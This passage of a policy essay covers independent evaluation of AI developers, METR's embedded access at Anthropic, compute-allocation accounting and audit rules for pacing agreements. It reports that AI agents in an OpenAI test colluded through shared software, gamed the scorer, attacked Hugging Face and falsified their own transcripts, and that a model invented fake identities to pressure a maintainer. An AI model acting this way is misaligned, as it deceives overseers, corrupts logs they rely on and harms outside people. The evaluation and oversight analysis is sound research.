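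The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for governments. They can draw on officials with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and both at first relied on developers' voluntary cooperation. They don't need that cooperation to test models whose weights have been published, such as the three from the Chinese company DeepSeek that CAISI compared with four American models in 2025.

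Outside testing can be risky too. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that, during a test by the UK institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on the methods these bodies use. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, but not China. By July 2025 they had run three joint tests. In one, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. In another, which covered ten languages and used more than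 6,000 newly translated prompts, members found that safeguards held up better in some languages than others and that AI graders were not always reliable. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, but focused on testing methods rather than the models' scores.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points members agree on. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, then choose whether to measure a model at its best or in ordinary use. They should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for faults, state their uncertainty and make the set-up realistic. Reports should describe each evaluation separately and give headline findings that a policymaker can follow. Tests should cover different languages and cultures.

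Members left open whether every test needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also did not settle what to test first with limited money and staff, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. They did not agree on how much to publish when the details might help someone reproduce a dangerous ability. Evaluators who work inside a company face the same question about its commercial secrets.

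### What the terms of access allow

An evaluator's conclusions can only be as strong as its access:

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | That a released model can do a task, or that a safeguard fails | What unreleased models can do, or what a model could do without its safeguards |
| The company's written case for safety | Whether the argument supports its conclusion | Whether the facts in it are true |
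| An internal model, with safeguards off and permission to fine-tune | A better estimate of the most the model can do, before release | How the company uses the model, or whether it has a stronger one |
| Logs and transcripts | What models did during a given period | What the logs missed or the company left out |
| Staff, records and internal systems | Whether the company's public account matches its own data | What staff conceal, or what the evaluator had no time to examine |

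Outside evaluators can learn a surprising amount by reading documents, without visiting the developer's offices. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. For an earlier report, Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reviewer with both versions can check whether the public one gives a misleading impression.

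Evaluators also need to be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and accepts free use of companies' models. One investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of free credits, which is less than 1% of the $71 million in funding commitments METR raised in six months of 2026. METR could probably do without the credits, but it still needs access that only the companies can give.

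METR acknowledged this pressure in its assessment of Anthropic, saying that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, Bot Mutiny reports. One member of the assessment team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but it doesn't remove the incentive to avoid criticising companies. That incentive would be weaker if the law required companies to give evaluators access, or if someone other than the company chose the evaluators.

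The right to publish matters just as much. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, four of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public then sees seven reviews, only one of them critical.

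Anthropic has since agreed to better terms for METR's embedded team. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. It can still redact confidential information, but METR may tell readers when it does.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR used this kind of access to ask how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, and held about fifteen interviews. In October, six METR staff received company computers, office space and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's risk-assessment team.

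*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling its access unprecedented. METR's evaluators saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, internal models' scores, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment for the assessment.

The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. That range reflects their judgment of all the evidence and is wider than the statistical interval for any one measure.

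The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. The benchmarks were also close to saturation.

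Scores from the most recent unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He argues that the unreleased models' scores rule that out.

Working out what caused the acceleration was harder. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% figure is exact and the contributions are additive, a rate that doubled with AI's help would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described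 early signs that it might soon be able to.

The public cannot check much of this. The evidence METR saw but could not describe includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The bottlenecks matter a great deal because they would show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's scientific judgment as well as its honesty.

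There is some reason to trust that judgment because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Evaluators who change their minds after seeing the data are more convincing than those who find what they predicted, although readers still can't tell whether they changed their minds for good reasons.

The access also showed that a public statement can be true but uninformative. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but put the speedup factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator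 implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know both conclusions, but the August wording alone would have given it little reason to suspect the second.

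Halfway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but that division is one of the facts a pacing agreement would most need, and METR had no right to insist on the check. METR did have the right to report that the check had been dropped, and without it nobody outside would have known that the check was planned.

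### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation at OpenAI was shorter and began with a known event. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must break into a program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had started leaving each other messages in software they shared for installing packages. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for ways to cheat.

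The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and organised joint projects to trick the automated scorer. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way.

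The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. METR and Redwood did not see that document before publication and did not check its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

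OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators asked how it had put together the data, and then what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of a project. It was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. If the investigators had left after two days, they would have published that mistake, or at least drawn conclusions from it.

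The transcripts were too long for three people to read in full, even with more time, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Reading only a sample can miss rare behaviour. If 13 of the 1,300 transcripts contained something nobody was looking for, reading 100 chosen at random would miss all 13 about 35% of the time. If the company chose the 100, nobody could calculate that chance.

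The records were not entirely reliable either. Agents had tried to edit or delete their own transcripts, and had found a way to make it look as if they had run a different command. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, though all the cases they saw were small. Evaluators normally trust logs and use them to check what people tell them. In future they may also have to ask whether the models could have altered the logs.

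Like Anthropic, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the result was very different. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30 word for word, had them paraphrase others, and removed some numbers. They said they had marked in the text every redaction that was important to their conclusions.

The subject probably explains much of the difference. Rivals learn little about training a better model from reading how some agents cheated in a test, but they would like to have estimates of algorithmic progress. Unfortunately, pacing depends mostly on information of the kind rivals want. The openness of the Hugging Face report is therefore a poor guide to what developers will let evaluators publish about the speed of their research.

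Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but no contract can remove this kind of pressure.

### Publishing the evidence or trusting the evaluator

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful now that leading companies have promised to let evaluators in. Giving six people staff badges shows that a company is open, but it produces evidence only if those people ask a good question, get the data they need to answer it and can report the answer in a form that others can assess. METR's access to Anthropic went a long way towards meeting the first two conditions, but much less far towards meeting the third.

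Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks the field is talking about verification too early. Her personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, so an auditor would have no established standard for checking such claims. A company may also have trained its models to do well on the tests that exist.

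Cotra first wants much more concrete evidence. Evaluators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses about risk, looking for inventive ways to test them, and publishing as much of their data and methods as they can. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could make the difficult scientific judgments themselves.

She expects three benefits. First, developers would learn what their rivals do in enough detail to try it themselves. They rarely share these details privately because talking to competitors is legally and socially awkward. Second, outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress than company employees do, could help decide what counts as safe enough. Third, everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to developers.

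A hypothetical example illustrates the last benefit. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is keeping its promise. Careful and friendly evaluators both pass 95% of honest developers, but the careful ones pass 10% of cheats and the friendly ones pass 60%. A pass from a careful evaluator raises the rival's confidence to 90%, while a pass from a friendly one raises it only to 61%. If the rival can't tell which kind of evaluator the developer used and thinks both equally likely, a pass raises its confidence to 73%.

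Whether this matters depends on how patient the rivals are. With the payoffs used earlier for two developers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a 5% false-alarm rate, patient rivals (δ = 0.9) need each check to catch at least 21% of cheating, and even the friendly evaluator catches 40%. Less patient rivals (δ = 0.6) need at least 77%, so they can cooperate only if they know the evaluator is careful.

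Anthropic argues for keeping some information confidential because it would help people misuse its models or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of compute and training. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. It wants evaluators to understand as much as the company does. Requiring full publication could easily make that harder, because a developer that expected everything to be published would show evaluators less.

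Confidential access has drawbacks, including the risk that the evaluator leaks information. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody had stolen a key for using public AI models, and that in May attackers had tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. Adding evaluators would increase the overall risk, because attackers would have more targets. If five organisations each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10%.

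Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable, and the Hugging Face report did not include the investigators' prompts or code. She disagrees most with the confidential approach when the evidence needs interpreting. An auditor can use private records to check a precisely defined promise, such as the 20% limit on capabilities research. But there is no agreed way to calculate how much AI is speeding up research, and METR's redacted evidence supported several readings. Outside scientists could have been most useful in interpreting that evidence, but they never saw it.

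Some options fall between a public report and a single trusted reader. Several evaluators could examine the same private evidence without consulting each other and publish their estimates side by side. If they got 1.4, 2 and 2.1, readers would learn something about the uncertainty without seeing training secrets. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment. Legislators could then see the evidence, but rivals would still have to trust someone else's reading of it.

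### What developers have to do by law

Anthropic and OpenAI admitted METR by choice. The main public commitments and laws differ in whether they require anyone outside the company to check what it says:

| Source | Status | Main duties | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, six companies | Internal controls and audits, board oversight | Companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators |
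| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Disclosure duties similar to the other two states' | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
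| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure | No routine audit, but regulators can test a model themselves |

The accord covers the most intrusive kind of checking but has the least force. Signatories promised to work with outside evaluators, but no law punishes a company that chooses an undemanding evaluator or gives a good one very little access. The pledge may have had some influence, since Anthropic cited the accord when it announced METR's access, but Anthropic had also made a similar commitment of its own that month.

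California's law requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and a company can comply by saying that none did. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company caught making one faces a penalty. New York also relies on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation by developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

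The EU's AI Act leaves routine testing to developers, and Article 55 requires them to evaluate their own models, including by trying to break the safeguards. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the source code. The Commission may do this when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice also commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

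Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will have to settle the same questions about records, time and publication that METR did. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Annual audits are also poorly suited to pacing AI development. If the time horizon of the best models kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase about tenfold between audits. Rivals in a slowdown may need to know within a quarter whether everyone is keeping to it.

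## Accounting for how AI companies use their computing power

A pacing agreement could limit research instead of the models it produces. Each developer would promise to use no more than a set share of its compute for capabilities research, leaving the rest for purposes such as serving customers or safety work. Rivals would then need regular reports on how each developer had used its chips, and evidence that those reports were accurate.

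### Why limit research instead of models

Limits on training compute, loss or test scores apply to one model at a time, and researchers can keep improving their methods while those limits hold. A limit on research compute slows that improvement too, so it should create less overhang. It takes effect before anyone has built a dangerous model, and a model can't lower the figure by doing badly on a test. Developers may also find it easier to accept, because they can sell the compute they no longer use for research. But someone has to decide which work counts as capabilities research, which is largely unnecessary with a limit on loss or training compute.

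The chips used in AI research are easier to track than the ideas behind it. Anthropic called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research when it released figures about its own work in September 2026, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every pacing agreement would need an account of how developers use their compute, even if the agreement limited something else. The exceptions are extreme measures such as switching the chips off. Suppose developers promise not to use a new model for research until it is three months old. One of them could break that promise on unmonitored chips, so the others need to know how it uses all its chips.

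A rule about the age of models is the main alternative to a cap on research compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a lag, which would let a developer do AI research only with models at least a set number of months old, and a freeze, which would forbid research with any model above a fixed level of capability. They think a compute cap is about as good as a lag or freeze, or slightly better, but say they may well change their minds. Ideally they would combine a cap with one of the other two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits.

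Other proposals depend on judgments about risk. IFP, an American think tank, would set thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. Developers would face incentives to move compute and staff into safety work, or into spreading the use of existing AI, only if they crossed a threshold. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a regime that would let developers advance whenever they had a strong safety case. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods, even if these were ten times less efficient. The group thinks this would be ideal if it were run well. But assessing risk is more subjective than counting chip-hours, and the group warns that an incompetent or malicious government could therefore do more damage under such a regime.

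### From a log of jobs to a published account

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The other details depend on the kind of job:

- For research, the log includes the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents it started.
- For customer use, it includes the model, the amount of text, and whether the company will train on the conversation. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer has an agreement that the company will not keep one.
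- For the company's own use of its models, it also includes links to any research jobs the model launched.
- For safety monitoring, it includes links to the jobs under observation.

Their mock-up of such a log includes a training job that takes 96,000 chip-hours, and the entry names the job's owner, script and dataset. Another entry records a customer's requests, which took 310 chip-hours and totaled 41 million tokens. A monitoring job covers the same number of tokens. An auditor could use such matches to check entries against each other and ask why similar requests to the same model had taken ten times as many chip-hours.

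The company next converts its different chips to one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion ratio can determine whether a company is within its limit. Suppose a developer uses 600,000 hours on H100s and 200,000 hours on a newer chip, and does all its capabilities research in 80,000 of the newer chip's hours. Capabilities research takes 18% of the total if one new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and 23% if it counts as four. A company could honestly use either ratio, because a chip can be four times as fast at one kind of work and only 2.5 times as fast at another. The parties should agree on the ratios in advance, and Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish them.

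AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, chips that are out of service and new racks not yet in use. Including idle compute in the total lowers the share that goes to capabilities research. If 7% of compute is idle, a developer that uses 20% of its total compute for capabilities research is using 21.5% of its active compute for that research.

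The company publishes the totals perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. Each report also includes the company's method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects.

Dean and Larsen give one example of an account without pacing and one with it:

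| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

In this example, pacing frees 46% of the company's compute. Of that, 32 percentage points go to customers, 7 to misuse classifiers and 7 to non-capabilities research, which includes safety research.

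*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), gives some reason to question that split. Gan models a developer that can take extra compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe is 75% at full speed, taking the compute from customers, mostly early on, cuts it to 51%. A 25% chance falls to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. These numbers depend on his assumptions about how fast safety research produces results and how much service customers can lose. But they suggest that how a developer uses the freed compute may matter as much as the cap, and the published account would show that use.

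### How much a cap would slow progress

A cap cuts the compute available for research, but research also needs labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If a developer cuts the compute share from 66% to 20% and its labour stays the same, progress continues at (20/66)^0.45, or 58%, of its former rate. But AI agents now do some of the labour, and they run on the same capped compute. If they did all of it, labour would fall in proportion and progress would continue at 30% of its former rate. If the equation is about right, the true figure would probably be between these two.

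The cap also applies to a share of compute, so the permitted amount grows as the company buys chips. A developer that cut its research share from 66% to 20% would be back to its original amount of research compute once its total had grown 3.3-fold, which would take about ten months if the total doubled every six months. The same cap also allows larger companies more research compute. At 20%, a developer with two million chips could still use 400,000 for capabilities research, which is more than a developer with half a million chips was using at 66%. A small company that is ahead because of its methods would have good reason to object to the cap.

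Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, so they argue that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

The effect of a cap depends partly on why progress has sped up. METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In the equation above, if labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth, which would reduce METR's 80% to about 44%. Cutting the compute for experiments would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right than if METR is. A cap has some effect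 either way, since it also covers the compute that AI researchers run on.

### What counts as capabilities research

Westover and Sheffield point out that the safest definition would count everything an AI company does, because no company could then escape the limit by renaming its work. But this would restrict safety research and customers' access to AI. Westover and Sheffield value that access because it spreads power and knowledge of what models can do. They therefore leave out some kinds of work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development, but would drop those two exceptions if judging them proved too hard.

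Westover and Sheffield intend their definition to let experts agree on how to classify a project even when they disagree about how useful it is. They don't intend it to measure how much each project improves AI. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also consider the classification of jobs that use very little compute unimportant.

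Some safety techniques also improve performance. Training a model to check its own answers, for example, reduces dangerous mistakes but also makes the model better at research. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, so this technique would fall under the cap. A small experiment with it would hardly affect the total, but applying it to a frontier model would. The developer could still do this work, but only by giving up some other capabilities research. This is a drawback, because some of the most useful safety work makes models more reliable and therefore more capable.

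The compute that produces customer conversations counts as ordinary service until the company trains on them. Dean and Larsen then count it as capabilities compute, whether the company uses the original text or a paraphrase. This is difficult to apply when the company decides to train on conversations after publishing its account. If it published in March and decided in June to train on February's conversations, it would have to correct the March account or count the compute in June. Either rule could work, but without an agreed rule some of this compute might never be counted. The count would also be hard to check for customers whose transcripts the company doesn't keep.

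An internal coding agent may repair a billing page and rewrite training code on the same day. The repair looks like narrow product development, but the rewrite is capabilities research, and its compute should be counted there. The log's links between agents and research jobs help reviewers separate the two. The links help less when the agent improves a general tool that every team uses. Under a rule of overcounting when in doubt, all work on that tool would count toward the cap, which might leave very little of a company's internal software work outside it.

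### What a sample of projects can show

The published descriptions of 30 projects give outsiders some way to check the classification. Dean and Larsen would choose the projects at random, weighted by compute, so a project that uses ten times as many chip-hours is ten times as likely to appear.

If a fraction m of the compute labelled "non-capabilities" is really capabilities compute, the chance that n samples include at least one wrongly labelled case is:

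1 − (1 − m)^n

If 10% is wrongly labelled, 30 samples have about a 96% chance of including at least one wrongly labelled case. At 2%, the chance is only about 45%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 samples. But taking 30 new samples for each of six accounts in a quarter would provide 180, which would have about a 97% chance of including a case if 2% stayed wrongly labelled throughout.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every doubtful project in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the chances with 30 samples fall to 79% and 26%, and raising the second to 95% takes about 300 samples. The company's own short description of a project may not be enough to recognise it as doubtful, so the auditor should also see the code and talk to the people doing the work.

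An auditor who finds no errors in 30 samples from one category can be 95% confident that less than about 9.5% of that category's compute is wrongly labelled. In the paced example above, non-capabilities research is 11% of all compute, so 9.5% of it is about 1% of the company's total. Customer service is 51% of all compute, so the same error rate there would be almost 5% of the total. The auditor therefore needs to sample the larger categories as well.

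If an honest company mislabels 2% of its non-capabilities compute by mistake, an auditor who checks samples of 30 and treats any error as a violation will wrongly accuse it after 45% of them. Acting only on three or more errors would cut this false-alarm rate to about 2%, but it would also lower the chance of catching a company that mislabels 10% from 96% to 59%. With one such check a quarter, that would still be enough to deter the patient rivals in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not the less patient ones.

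### Where the accounts could be wrong

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is good enough to verify a slowdown. A company losing ground because of a cap will be under pressure to find ways around it. They argue that more thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. The 6% figure is an estimate for a scheme that was still a proposal, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of it.

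If the error is 6% of all compute, a company that reports 20% could be using 26%. By the equation above, its progress would then be about 13% faster if its labour stayed the same, and 30% faster if AI did all the labour on the same chips. This advantage is noticeable but far smaller than the gain from ignoring the cap. To prove it was below 20%, a company would have to report 14% or less.

Dean and Larsen worry most about misclassification and outside compute. Work on outside compute may not appear in the company's log, so an auditor would need other evidence of it, such as contracts and bills for computing services. Dean and Larsen also want each report to state that the company is not doing capabilities research under another label or on outside compute. An employee who knew otherwise could then point to a specific false statement.

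They would first put the accounts in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures or another document that carries serious penalties for false reporting. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures themselves, to be sure they were not lying. This would not stop executives who were willing to lie, or a group of employees who hid their work from the executives.

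Readings from the chips can provide another check. AI chips already report their power use, temperature, clock speed and memory use, which usually differ between training a model and running it for customers. A chip the company lists as idle should not be drawing full power. However, the company normally controls the software that collects these readings. The readings also cannot show the purpose of a job, since a safety experiment and a capabilities experiment may involve similar training. Auditors would still need the code, the data and an explanation from the staff.

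### Anthropic's three measures

Two months before Dean and Larsen published their proposal, Anthropic released figures on AI's share of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its division of compute. Anthropic said it would expect the figures to change if developers coordinated on pacing. It planned for embedded evaluators from several organisations to monitor the figures.

Anthropic measures AI's share of research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and grouped them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and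 a separate Claude evaluator assigned it a level.

By August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, and did none of the measured work entirely by itself. The increase is too large for moderate grading errors to explain, but different Claude models may make the same mistakes about what counts as leading a task. Human reviewers could check for this by regrading a random sample.

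The 26% figure doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI made that part of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of only 1.35-fold. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, if the remaining tasks delay everything else.

Anthropic's figures on oversight come from two kinds of monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen and can block them. In August it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. The other examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority.

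A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses most of what they try. To tell these apart, Anthropic would need to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor caught. The number of human reviews is easier to interpret. People see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so oversight depends heavily on how well AI prioritizes transcripts for review.

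Anthropic measured how it divided its compute between AI development and safety research from 13 to 20 July. A single week can be misleading. A developer that uses 70% of its compute for capabilities research during a three-month training run and 30% in the rest of the year averages 40%, but no single week would show that. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not measure the company's overall effort on safety. An agreement that required a minimum share for safety could simply encourage developers to run experiments that use more compute.

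A full account of a company's computing use would need the same categories every time, a continuous record, and an outside check like the one Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment.

### Other measures of how far AI has automated research

Accounts of computing power show how much of it a company uses for research, but not how far AI has taken over that research. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concluded that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast this automation, and that almost all the evidence comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. It warned that an intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect, or to rule out, in advance.

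*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) proposes tracking automation task by task. O\*NET is the US government's database of the tasks that make up different jobs. Epoch AI, which published the proposal, is also the source of Anthropic's automation scale. A list of tasks can show that AI has taken over coding but not the choice of experiments, a difference that a single score would hide. The list needs regular updates because automation changes the tasks. If people stop writing code and spend their days checking AI's code, an old list would no longer describe their work.

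Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and argue that no single one is enough. They want to know whether automation speeds up capabilities faster than safety, and whether it widens the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Several of their measures would be useful for pacing, but each can mislead:

| Measure | What a rise might mean | What else could cause it |
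|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research | AI could take over more research | Training on similar test problems |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | AI is making researchers faster | Overoptimism, or the wording of the survey |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as chips, instead of people | AI is replacing human researchers | Higher chip prices |
| Share of researchers' time spent checking AI's work | AI is producing more of the research | AI is making more mistakes |
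| Number of incidents in which AI works against the people in charge | Oversight is failing | Better detection |

Measures are more informative in combination. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in research done by AI.

Staff surveys are cheap, but earlier research by METR had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from them. This was one reason METR gave little weight to the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR also criticised the argument based on the survey for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A scale with several levels is better suited to detecting such a speed-up.

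Two companies could agree on how much AI raises their staff's productivity and still disagree widely about how much this speeds up AI progress, and so about whether an intelligence explosion is close. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's statement that progress would double only if the productivity gain were about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. The post suggests that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough.

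Chan and colleagues suggest that companies start with headcount, compute distribution and capital share, which are fairly easy to collect. Outside researchers can estimate the first two from public sources. Governments could collect more sensitive figures in confidence, including incidents in which AI worked against its overseers, and publish only industry totals. Totals would protect companies less well in this industry than in a larger one. If only three developers report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the combined figure for the other two.

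## Checking an agreement between states

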